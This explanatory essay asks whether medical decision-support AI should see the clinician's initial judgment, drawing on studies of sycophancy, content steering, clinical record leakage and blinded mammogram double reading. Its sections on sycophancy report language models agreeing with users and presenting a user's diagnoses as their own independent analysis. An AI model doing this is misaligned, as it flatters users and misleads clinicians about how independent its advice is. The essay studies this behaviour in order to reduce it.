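# Should decision-support AI be blinded to the human's initial judgment?

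## What it means to hide a judgment from an AI adviser

Decision-support AI is software that advises a person who makes the final decision. It may give a doctor a list of possible diagnoses, give a forecaster a probability, or mark a suspicious patch on a scan. People who consult such a system usually have a view of the case already, and a chatbot makes it easy to include that view with the question. Whoever designs the procedure decides whether the system should receive that view before answering.

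*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that enrolled doctors in the winter of 2024–25. Some of them read a written case, noted three suspected diagnoses, and pasted both the case and the diagnoses into a customized version of the language model GPT-4. The model replied with a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of five conditions that could explain the findings. If all three of a doctor's suspicions are on that list, the match looks like confirmation. Nearly all the doctors in the trial said afterwards that the system's recommendations had raised their confidence in their own lists.

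The value of the agreement depends on why the physician's three diagnoses are on the model's list. If the model would have listed them from the history alone, it reached them independently, and the physician has some reason to feel surer. If it listed them because the physician typed them in, the physician has learned nothing. The list looks the same in both cases, but there is reason to suspect the second. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in 48% of the model's lists when it had been given them, and in 3% when it had not.

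The physician's three diagnoses are an *initial judgment*, meaning what the human believes about the case before consulting the AI. This can be a diagnosis, a plan or a probability. *Blinding* means keeping that judgment out of what the adviser sees. This differs from telling the adviser to ignore the judgment, as the trial did. The model's standing instructions were to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's input, but it could already see that input.

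*Anchoring* is the pull of a previously seen answer on a later judgment. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65, and paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect. The wheel's number carries no information about Africa, so any movement toward it is a mistake. But a physician's diagnosis is informative, so an adviser may be right to move some way toward it. This is a large part of why the psychology of anchoring cannot justify blinding without further evidence.

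*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from *content steering*, in which a model includes the user's diagnoses or plans in its answer beyond what it would have produced alone. Readers can often spot flattery, but steering is harder to see because the borrowed items appear in the model's list as if its own analysis had produced them. To measure steering, Lopez and colleagues run the model on the case with and without the clinician's reasoning and compare how many of the clinician's items appear each time. A physician at work normally has only the answer produced with the reasoning attached, so they can't make this comparison.

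### Why a model might lean toward the user

Part of the explanation is how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a separate reward model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. If the raters like answers that side with the user, the reward model learns to reward agreement as well as accuracy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest two reasons raters might prefer such answers. They may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. The paper also cites an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters tended to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs even after controlling for truthfulness.

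Shapira and colleagues then worked out when such a taste changes a model's behaviour. In an idealized version of the training, the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

where π_base is the model before this stage, *r* is the learned reward and β is how hard the training pushes. Answers gain or lose probability according to their reward. Now take a prompt that contains a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Under light training, the endorsing share grows if endorsing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. The size of the shift also scales with p(1 − p), where *p* is the endorsing share beforehand. A model that already corrects the error almost every time hardly moves, while a model that is evenly split has the most room to move. That is awkward for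 second opinions, which people tend to want on hard cases.

To measure how often sycophantic answers score higher, the same researchers planted a wrong belief in factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the best-scoring of many answers made the output more sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after the model, already in public use, became excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

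Approval training is probably not the only reason models defer to a user's stated view. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 snapshots of open models, some from before any such training and some from after. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without an added line such as "I think the answer is B". The "base" models, from before approval training, already shifted toward the named option, and shifted further when the line cited a professor than when it cited a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The later training added a tendency to abandon an answer once the user objected to it in conversation.

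A diagnosis pasted in with a patient's history is a claim in the prompt, so on this account better approval training would not remove its influence. Yao and colleagues also tested a line that mentioned an option without endorsing it, and this produced between half and all of the shift that the professor's endorsement did. Much of the effect therefore comes from the mention itself, which is a good reason to remove the diagnosis instead of adding an instruction to disregard it. The main experiments used small models and measured only a single-letter answer, so the results may not apply to large models that reason at length before answering.

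Who makes the claim matters in medicine too. In *ROUNDS* (2026), models saw all the clinical evidence and then received the same wrong diagnosis from either a clinician or a layperson. On one dermatology dataset, their average final accuracy was 34.1% when the advice came from a clinician and 61.0% when it came from a layperson. Deferring more to clinicians is sensible in general, but it also means that the users most likely to consult a diagnostic system are the ones whose mistakes mislead it most.

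### The conclusion, the reasoning and the evidence

The instruction to "hide the physician's judgment" is unclear because it doesn't specify which parts of the physician's note to hide. The note might contain a conclusion (the patient probably has a clot in the lung), reasoning (the swollen leg and recent long flight suggest a clot), and evidence (the pulse is 115).

Removing the conclusion but leaving the reasoning achieves little, since anyone who reads two sentences on why the patient's flight matters can infer the diagnosis. Removing the reasoning as well blinds the AI more thoroughly, but it can also remove observations that doctors record nowhere else, such as how ill the patient looked. The evidence has to stay, because the AI needs it to form an opinion.

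Unfortunately, the evidence often reveals the conclusion, because doctors' suspicions guide which facts they gather. An order for a test of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, suggests that somebody suspected a heart attack, whatever the result. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) call such orders "clinician-initiated" data, along with non-routine prescriptions and referrals, and distinguish them from measurements of the patient's body. To test how well models could perform without those measurements, they trained them on demographic and admission details and the first day's billing charges from 42.9 million hospital admissions. The charges record what the staff did and contain no laboratory values.

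The billing model scored 0.89 at predicting death in hospital, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. Published models with access to the full medical record had reached 0.95. The comparison is loose, because the hospitals differed and the billing model often had much less than a day of data. Still, a model that had data on little beyond what doctors had chosen to do came close to models that also had data on the patients' condition.

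Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, found the same pattern in individual laboratory tests. They studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 common tests. For 233 of the tests, simply having the test ordered was associated with the patient's odds of surviving three years. They compared the timing of the order with the test result for 174 tests, and the timing predicted survival better for 118 of them.

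None of these models were chatbots, and they predicted outcomes, not diagnoses. But they show that a model can detect a doctor's suspicion from the record. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how this could go wrong. A doctor orders a test because they fear a grave condition, then drops the idea when the result is normal, but the model still rates the patient as high risk because the test was ordered. An adviser that behaved like this would present the doctor's own discarded hypothesis as an outside opinion, even though nobody had told it what the doctor thought.

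The wording of a patient's history may also reveal what the doctor suspects. A doctor who suspects the heart asks whether the pain spreads to the arm and writes down the answer, while one who suspects the stomach asks about meals. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical language models are less accurate when the history is in the patient's own voice, so phrasing can change how a model interprets a case. This does not prove that a doctor's phrasing conveys the doctor's hypothesis to the model, but it very likely does sometimes.

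A chat model reads everything in the conversation, including things the user typed several messages earlier, so it is blind to the user's judgment only if somebody arranges for it to be. An image classifier that takes only pixels has nowhere for a doctor to type an opinion, but the image itself can reveal a clinician's suspicion. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma classifier on 130 moles, photographed with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. The classifier correctly cleared 84.1% of the harmless moles when they were unmarked, 45.8% when there was ink beside them, and 97.2% once the researchers had cropped the ink out. The researchers suggest that marked moles in the training images were disproportionately melanomas, so the classifier had learned to treat the ink as a sign of melanoma.

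### Four orders of work

Blinding depends partly on the order in which the human and the AI make their judgments, and that order affects the human as well as the AI. Four arrangements cover most of what people have tried or proposed.

| Order of work | What the human has seen before judging | What the AI has seen before answering | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | The case and the AI's answer | The case | The human decides |
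| AI-second, judgment shown | The case | The case and the human's judgment | The human keeps or revises the judgment |
| AI-second, judgment hidden | The case | The case | The human reads the AI's answer, then keeps or revises the judgment |
| Independent-first protocol | The case | The case | Each sees the other's opinion and may revise |

In an AI-first protocol, the AI gives its opinion before there is a human judgment to hide, but the human may then anchor on the AI's opinion. If the human goes first and the AI sees the judgment, the AI may anchor on it instead. Hiding the judgment keeps the two opinions independent, but it also prevents the AI from answering the human's argument or pointing out a hole in it. An independent-first protocol adds a *reveal step*, a later stage at which the two sides exchange opinions, which is meant to make such responses possible again.

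These arrangements are easy to confuse in practice. Everett and colleagues meant their system to produce two independent assessments and then a synthesis. But the doctors who went first pasted in their answers along with the case, which made the procedure AI-second with the judgment shown. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" habit, in which the clinician gets the AI's list before typing in any reasoning. This is AI-first only if the clinician has not already settled on a view, which the software cannot observe.

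### What would count as evidence

The simplest test is to give one model the same cases with and without the human's judgment. If its answers hardly differ, there is no point in blinding that model. If they do differ, the choice depends partly on how often the human is right. Suppose a correct judgment raises the model's accuracy by 5 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 20. Showing the judgments then improves overall accuracy only if the humans are right more than 80% of the time.

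However, that calculation makes showing the AI the human's judgment look more useful than it is. When a model repeats a physician's correct diagnosis, its score goes up but the physician is no better off. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the gains they measured after expert input include both real improvement and this kind of repetition, which are difficult to separate. The human's final decision is the better measure. Blinding is worthwhile if people who consult a blinded adviser correct more of their own mistakes without abandoning too many correct initial judgments.

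The case against blinding would be strong if final decisions took longer and were no better, or if doctors dismissed a blinded adviser's disagreements because it had not addressed their reasons. It would also be strong if a simpler remedy, such as telling the model that the user is unsure, protected its answer from the user's influence just as well. A trial that finds no difference would be harder to interpret, because the blinding may have failed. If the researchers removed the physician's conclusion but left in a record full of tests ordered to confirm it, the adviser may have been able to infer the conclusion in both groups.

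## The value of an independent second opinion in theory

A second opinion can improve on the first because the two sets of mistakes partly cancel. Suppose a physician and an AI each estimate how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and each one's errors have variance s², the average squared error. The physician takes the midpoint of the two estimates. If the two errors have correlation r, the midpoint's error has variance

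(s² + s² + 2rs²) / 4 = s²(1 + r) / 2

When the errors are unrelated (r = 0), the variance of the average is 0.5s², so adding the AI's estimate halves the variance. When r = 0.6, the variance of the average is 0.8s². The AI is as accurate as before, but consulting it removes only a fifth of the variance.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, asked how many independent sources would be as precise as *n* dependent ones. If every pair of sources has correlation r, the answer is

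n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Two opinions correlated at r = 0.6 are worth 1.25 independent ones. Adding more equally correlated advisers soon adds little, because together they can never be worth more than 1/r independent opinions, about 1.67 here. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit for experts who report probabilities.

Correlations this high are common among human experts. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites an average of 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising pages, and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. At 0.76, two doctors would be worth 1.14 independent ones. That estimate is probably too low, because the formula needs the correlation between the experts' errors and these figures measure the correlation between their opinions. Experts' opinions can also agree because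 they are both right.

Blinding an AI removes only the extra correlation that arises when it reads the physician's judgment, so r does not fall to zero. Experts who never speak to each other still read the same data and learn from the same textbooks, and a language model does too. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert's opinion is a weighted sum of cues, such as test results, plus noise. If a physician relied on one cue and an AI on another, and the two cues had a correlation of 0.6, their opinions would have a correlation of up to 0.6.

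Still, the harm from that extra correlation can outweigh a large gain in accuracy. If an independent adviser's error variance is 1.5 times the physician's s², the midpoint of their estimates has variance (s² + 1.5s²)/4, or 0.625s². This is lower than the 0.8s² from the more accurate adviser with r = 0.6. The independent adviser gives the better midpoint until its error variance reaches 2.2 times the physician's. So a designer who shows the AI the physician's view to raise the AI's own accuracy may be making it a worse adviser.

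### What agreement is worth

A physician can't average a diagnosis of pneumonia with one of a clot in the lung, but can learn from whether the AI agrees. That agreement is much less informative if the AI copies the physician's initial judgment.

Suppose a clinician is right in 70% of cases, and a blinded AI is right in 80%, regardless of whether the clinician is right. When the clinician is wrong, the blinded AI gives the same wrong answer 5% of the time. A second AI sees the clinician's answer, copies it in a random half of cases, and otherwise behaves like the blinded one. When the clinician is right, the second AI is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.90. When the clinician is wrong, it repeats the error with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525.

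| | Blinded AI | AI that copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% | 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% | 0.30 × 0.525 = 15.75% |
| They agree | 57.5% | 78.75% |
| Clinician is right, given agreement | 56 / 57.5 = 97% | 63 / 78.75 = 80% |
| Only the AI is right | 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% | 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 12% |
| Only the clinician is right | 0.70 × 0.20 = 14% | 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 7% |
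| AI's overall accuracy | 80% | 75% |

Agreement with the blinded AI should raise the clinician's confidence from 70% to 97%, compared with only 80% for the copying AI. A clinician who doesn't know about the copying will therefore be far too confident when the two agree. The copying AI also gives the right answer when the clinician is wrong in only 12% of all cases, compared with 24% for the blinded AI. A benchmark that scored the AI alone would barely detect these differences, because the copying AI's accuracy is only 5 points lower.

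Copying halves the cases in which the AI might talk the clinician out of a correct answer, but in this example that doesn't make up for the loss. If the clinician ignores the AI, final accuracy is 70% with either system. If the clinician always adopts the AI's answer, accuracy is 80% with the blinded AI and 75% with the copying AI. If the clinician looks into each disagreement and picks the right answer three times in four when one of the two is right, accuracy is 84.5% with the blinded AI and 77.25% with the copying AI. The blinded AI gives higher final accuracy as long as the clinician's way of handling disagreements is better than ignoring them.

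These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the blinded AI repeats the clinician's errors only 5% of the time. If the same misleading symptom often fools both, and the rate is 20%, an answer they agree on is 90% likely to be correct instead of 97%. The example also assumes that the unblinded AI copies the clinician at random. An AI that relied on the clinician only when its own evidence was weak would do less harm and might do some good.

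### What the AI could learn from the judgment

The argument for giving the AI the clinician's judgment is that it may contain information the AI lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine et al., 2023) gives a simple model in which an outcome is the sum of two parts, X and U, plus noise. An algorithm has access only to X, say the patient's chart, but uses it precisely. An expert sees both X and U, say how the patient looks, but registers only whether each is good or bad. The algorithm can easily be more accurate, yet the expert's prediction contains information about U that no algorithm could extract from the chart. An AI that outperforms doctors might therefore still improve by using their judgments.

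An ideal Bayesian, who updates correctly on all evidence, would never be worse off for seeing the human's initial judgment, because they could always ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the *marginal value* of a source as how much it reduces expected loss when added to what the decision-maker already has, assuming the best possible use. This value is never negative, and it can greatly exceed the source's value on its own. The paper's example is a rare disease for which neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's would justify treatment alone, but the two together could.

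In a hypothetical example, one patient in 1,000 has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 999. The doctor's bedside findings are 30 times more likely in a patient with the disease than in one without it. The same is true of the pattern the AI detects in the laboratory results, and the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the patient has the disease. Either piece alone raises the odds to 30 to 999, a probability of 3%. Both together raise the odds to 900 to 999, or 47%. An AI that never learned of the bedside findings would report 3% and recommend no treatment.

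But suppose the AI takes the doctor's view into account and reports 47%. If the doctor assumes that this figure rests on the laboratory results alone and adds the bedside findings to it, those findings are counted twice and the odds become 27,000 to 999, or 96%. To prevent this, the ideal adviser has to report both the 3% it reached unaided and the 47% that includes the doctor's findings. In practice, the most reliable way to get the unaided number from a language model is to record it before showing the model the doctor's view. This weakens the ideal adviser as an argument against blinding, because it supports showing the AI the doctor's judgment at some stage but doesn't require showing it before the first answer.

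A doctor can often enter their observations without their conclusion. The conclusion is useful to the AI mainly when it reflects something the doctor noticed but can't put into words.

The argument so far assumes an honest adviser. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised to users who don't know how reliable it is. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company's best policy is to shift some answers toward what the user already believes, even though it gains nothing from agreement itself. The company can't do this if its system never receives the user's belief, which is a reason to blind even a model whose training did not reward agreement.

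### Testing whether human judgments add information

Researchers can test whether a human expert uses information that is missing from the recorded data. Alur and colleagues look for pairs of cases that are nearly identical in the recorded data and swap the expert's two predictions. If the expert relied only on that data, the swap should make no difference to accuracy on average. They repeat the random swapping many times and count how often the shuffled predictions do at least as well as the real ones. If this rarely happens, the expert was using other information. They applied the test to emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the gut. They found strong evidence that the physicians used information missing from a standard risk score, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians.

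Nearly identical pairs are hard to find when the case is an X-ray. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead sort cases into groups that "look the same" to a whole class of algorithms. Within such a group S, no algorithm *f* in the class can tell which patients are ill, or formally

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

where X is the image, Y is the true condition and α is close to zero. One then checks whether the human's predictions covary with Y inside the group. If they do, the human adds information, and a simple regression on the human's prediction within the group beats every algorithm in the class. Apart from a small approximation error, it lowers the squared error by at least four times the square of that covariance.

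One study had eight leading algorithms and three radiologists check 500 chest X-rays for a partly or fully collapsed lung. On average, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But for 148 of the patients (29.6%), all eight algorithms reported a collapse. In this group, the three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients without a collapse, but missed between 7% and 27% of those with one.

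The radiologists had only the X-ray, so they had no private information. They read the same image differently, so a human judgment can be informative even when the AI has all the evidence. However, the study treated the majority vote of five other radiologists as the truth, so any habit that radiologists share would count as accuracy.

These tests show that the information exists, but not that a chat model would extract it from a typed diagnosis, since in both papers a statistical procedure handles the human's predictions. The same question arises in forecasting, where researchers can measure what information a model has beyond the market price.

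### How well people combine the two opinions

In most decision support, a person combines the AI's opinion with their own to reach the final judgment, and people do make the double-counting mistake in the rare-disease example. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, first circulated in 2023) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They scored the readings against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

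The AI classifier received only the image, so it was blind to the radiologist's opinion. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC, the 0.5-to-1 measure also used for the hospital billing model, was 0.85, and a statistical combination of the human and AI predictions reached 0.88. Yet giving radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their readings on average. Readings improved when the AI gave the condition a very low probability and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. Giving radiologists the clinical history, which the AI lacked, brought their readings 4% closer to the specialists' view.

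To find out why, the researchers compared each radiologist's probabilities for the same patient with and without the AI. They worked in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. The model that fitted best was

log-odds with AI = 0.26 × (AI's evidence, treated as independent) + 0.88 × (own log-odds)

A perfect Bayesian would first remove from the AI's evidence whatever the radiologist had already seen in the image, then give each term a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they also treated its reading as independent of their own. Underweighting alone could not have made their estimates worse, since they would still have moved in the right direction, only too little. Treating the AI as independent can move them in the wrong direction. For example, a radiologist might see a faint shadow and put the chance of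 disease at 50%, while the AI, looking at the same shadow, gives 30%, which is well above the rate among patients in general. A radiologist who treats the 30% as new evidence will raise their estimate. They should lower it, because they have already counted the shadow and the AI rated it less likely to be disease. On average, the radiologists in the study raised their probabilities when the AI's prediction lay between 20% and 60%, where correct updating would have lowered them.

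If radiologists overestimate the independence of an AI that hasn't seen their notes, they will probably do so at least as much with one that has. Amin and colleagues analyse how this mistake affects decisions as the overlap between the human's and the AI's information grows. With little overlap, people benefit from the AI despite the mistake. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes them worse off and only a strong one helps. With high overlap, the best arrangement is always for either the human or the AI to decide alone. The overlap in their model comes from shared evidence, but an AI that uses the human's judgment adds to it.

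### Can users discount a sycophantic adviser?

Blinding would be less important if people could correct for an AI's lean in their heads. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, describe a model in which they can. Two users disagree about some number. The AI has its own noisy estimate *s* and sends each user the message

m = s + βd

where d is +1 or −1 according to which way the user leans, and β is the strength of the sycophancy. Users who know the usual β subtract it and recover the AI's estimate.

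Suppose one user expects 10 and another expects −10, the AI's estimate is 0, β is 4, and each user gives the AI's estimate the same weight as their own. The AI sends 4 to the first user and −4 to the second. Users who know about the slant correct both messages to 0 and end up at 5 and −5, as they would with an honest adviser. Naive users take the messages at face value and end up at 7 and −7, so they also move closer together, but by less than informed users do. Advice moves the two users further apart only if the sycophancy exceeds what they expect by more than 10, which is how far each started from the AI's estimate.

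Even well-informed users lose some accuracy if the AI's slant varies from one answer to the next, because they can subtract only the average slant. If the slant varies as much as the AI's own error does, they should cut the weight they give the AI from a half to a third.

The accompanying experiment involved 1,510 US adults and 30 decision tasks, including dividing money between savings and shares, sharing a sum with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Each participant did ten. They first indicated which way they leaned, then either decided straight away or chatted for a few minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The suggested opening message to the chatbot included this leaning. In some chats the researchers also instructed the chatbot to help the participant feel confident in that choice.

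The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 28.7 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when the consideration favoured the participant's leaning, and the deliberately sycophantic version was 58.7 points more likely to do so. Even so, the ordinary chatbot brought participants with opposite leanings closer together by 0.216 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between those who had no chat. It also improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap by only 0.033 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

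This is good evidence that a sycophantic adviser can be better than none. It is much weaker evidence against blinding, because every chatbot in the experiment could learn the participant's leaning, leaving no blinded one for comparison. It also doesn't show that people correct for the chatbot's slant. The model predicts that experienced users will do this better, and people who used AI at least weekly did converge more, but they may differ from less frequent users in many ways.

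Discounting is also easier in the model than it would be in medicine, because a constant added to a number can be subtracted. A clinician who knows that the AI copies half the time can correctly treat an answer they agree on as 80% likely to be right instead of 97%. But the clinician cannot tell which agreements were copies, and discounting cannot recover the right answers that the copying replaced. Selective evidence creates a similar problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers an AI that offers only examples that fit the user's hypothesis. A rational user who takes them for a fair sample grows more certain without getting closer to the truth. A user who realized this could ignore the examples, but would still lack the ones that the AI left out.

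### When theory favours blinding

The case for blinding the AI's first answer is strongest when the AI already has most of the evidence behind the human's judgment, or can get the rest as observations, without the human's conclusion. A radiologist and an AI reading the same scan have nearly the same evidence, but an AI may lack what a doctor has just learned from examining a patient, especially if the notes are sparse.

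The case for blinding also depends on who combines the opinions. If a human will weigh the AI's answer against their own view, and the AI has already included that view in its answer, the view may be counted twice. If the AI's answer is final, hiding the human's judgment loses information, unless a rule outside the model combines the two, an approach that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) investigates. There is also more reason to blind an AI meant to catch mistakes than one meant to give the single most accurate answer, because when an AI copies the human's judgment, the number of mistakes it corrects falls much faster than its accuracy.

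A large or erratic lean toward the user's view is a good reason to blind the AI, particularly when the answer is a diagnosis and not a number, but a small, steady lean that users know about is a poor one. Users also have to know that the AI is blind, so that they stop correcting for its slant. In the example with leanings of 10 and −10, people who kept subtracting a slant of 4 after the AI was blinded would end up at 3 and −3 instead of 5 and −5, giving up more of their own view than the evidence warrants.

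## Human readers of medical images, blinded and unblinded

Breast cancer screening provides the largest real-world record of second opinions given with and without sight of the first. European guidelines recommend that two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), a practice called *double reading*. Each reader decides whether to *recall* the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer, so readers have to weigh the risk of missing a cancer against the risk of alarming a healthy woman.

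A second reader finds more cancers but also recalls more women who do not have cancer. In one region of the Netherlands, second readers who could not see the first readers' decisions raised the number of cancers found in 99,013 screens from 616 to 698. They recalled 612 women whom the first reader would not have recalled, and 530 of those women did not have cancer.

When the two readers disagree, some programmes recall the woman if either reader wants to. Others use *arbitration*, in which a third reader or a small group decides. The UK government's *Arbitration guidance* for breast screening calls arbitration the gold standard. But arbitrators normally see a case only if the second reader disagrees with the first, and a second reader who knows the first decision may go along with it. In a 1967 book on errors in radiology, Smith gave the name *alliterative error* to this repetition of one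 reader's mistake by the next.

### A million English screens

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined how often second readers go along with the first, using the records of 1,119,191 women screened at 43 English centres between 2012 and 2014. A setting in the screening software replaced the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered", which blinded the second reader for 34.2% of the women. Blinded readers could still have looked up the decision in the paper notes, but few would have had time. All the centres sent disagreements to arbitration.

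| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader recalls a woman the first reader recalled* | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Second reader recalls a woman the first reader cleared* | 2.33% | 2.32% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Positive predictive value (recalled women who had cancer) | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Women in whom screening found cancer | 0.88% | 0.86% |
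| Sensitivity (women with cancer whom the centre recalled) | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Specificity (women without cancer whom the centre cleared) | 96.89% | 96.68% |

*Estimates for a woman of average age at her first screen.

Second readers who could see that the first reader had recalled a woman were about five percentage points more likely to agree. Seeing that the first reader had cleared her made no difference. This may be because readers clear about 95% of women, so second readers already expect a clearance. A recall is unusual, and a second reader who overrules one risks being blamed for a missed cancer. Cooper and colleagues did not observe how the readers worked, so they could not test these explanations.

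When a second reader copies a first reader's recall, the case usually bypasses arbitration. Second readers disagreed with 38.6% of first readers' recalls when blinded and 33.0% when unblinded. If the unblinded readers had disagreed as often as the blinded ones, arbitrators would have had about 2,200 more women's recalls to review. Arbitrators clear many such women, which fits the lower recall rate under blinding. There were about 22 fewer false alarms per 10,000 women screened when second readers were blinded.

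Blinding had no clear effect on the number of cancers found. After adjustment for age and screening history, the odds of finding a cancer were 3% higher when the second reader was blinded, but the data were compatible with anything from 3% lower to 9% higher. Sensitivity, which also counts cancers diagnosed in the three years after a clear screen, was nearly the same.

Blinding may not have caused all of the fall in recalls. First readers have no earlier decision to copy, but they also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09%, against 5.35% where the second reader was not). Among second readers, the figures were 4.73% and 5.18%, so the gap among first readers was more than half as large as the gap among second readers. Centres that blinded their readers may have had more experienced staff or different patients. First readers may also behave differently when they know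 that a colleague will see their decision, or improve with practice at reading independently.

To check whether differences between centres explained the result, Cooper and colleagues looked at six centres that used both blinded and unblinded reading. Among the 179,573 women screened there, blinding was associated with 12% lower odds of recall, close to the 13% in the main analysis. This makes differences between centres a less likely explanation, although readers within a centre could still have differed.

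The evidence of copying is stronger than the evidence of better outcomes. Two other explanations for the lower agreement at the blinded centres do not fit the data. If first readers there had recalled only the more suspicious cases, second readers should have agreed with them more often. If second readers there had simply been reluctant to recall anyone, they should have recalled fewer of the women whom the first reader had cleared, but they recalled just as many.

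### When every disagreement leads to a recall

In the south of the Netherlands, researchers compared blinded and unblinded reading in a programme that had no arbitration and recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall. The programme switched between the two methods every month, so the readers and patients should have been much the same in both conditions, which makes this a fairer comparison than the English one. *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader* (Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues, 2015) reports on 84,927 of these screens between 2009 and 2011.

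Blinding raised sensitivity from 76.0% to 83.2% and the share of women who had a false alarm from 2.2% to 2.6%. For every 1,000 women screened, the programme found about 0.9 more cancers and recalled 4.4 more women. In England, by contrast, blinding was associated with fewer recalls and no clear change in cancers found.

The rule for settling disagreements explains much of this contrast. In the Dutch programme, either reader could recall a woman, so a second reader who copied a recall did not change the outcome, but one who copied a clearance could prevent a recall. In England, arbitrators settled disagreements, so a second reader who copied a recall could send a healthy woman for tests that the arbitrators would have spared her.

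The Dutch counts show that unblinded second readers copied both recalls and clearances. Blinding more than doubled disagreements, from 8.3 to 19.2 per 1,000 screens. The number of women whom both readers wanted to recall fell from 20.2 to 14.4 per 1,000, while total recalls rose from 28.5 to 33.6. So an unblinded second reader would probably have gone along with a recall in about half of the extra disagreements and with a clearance in the other half.

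English readers showed no sign of copying clearances, and blinding increased their disagreements only from 3.37% to 3.57% of screens. The different rules may also be part of the reason. A Dutch reader who saw that a colleague wanted a recall had nothing to gain by objecting, since the woman would be recalled anyway. One who saw a clearance knew that a lone vote for recall would send the woman to hospital, whereas in England it would only have sent her images to an arbitrator. No one has tested this explanation, but if it is right, the rule for settling disagreements affects how much readers copy as well as how much the copying matters.

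The Dutch researchers later had a third radiologist review the disputed cases to estimate how arbitration would have changed the results. Klompenhouwer and colleagues also considered a compromise in which the third reader would settle only disagreements about low-suspicion findings, and the programme would still recall the other disputed cases.

| How the programme settles disagreements | Second reader | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 screens | Sensitivity |
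|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall every disputed case | Blinded | 3.4% | 7.5 | 83.2% |
| | Not blinded | 2.8% | 6.6 | 76.0% |
| Third reader settles low-suspicion cases only | Blinded | 2.8% | 7.3 | 81.2% |
| | Not blinded | 2.5% | 6.5 | 74.6% |
| Third reader settles every disputed case | Blinded | 2.2% | 6.8 | 76.0% |
| | Not blinded | 2.3% | 6.3 | 72.7% |

With full arbitration, blinding no longer increases recalls, which matches the English result. The compromise, blinded reading with arbitration of low-suspicion cases, looks better still. It would have recalled the same share of women as the unblinded programme without arbitration, with a sensitivity of 81.2% instead of 76.0%. These are projections because the third reader's decisions affected no patients, and a radiologist might be more cautious in practice.

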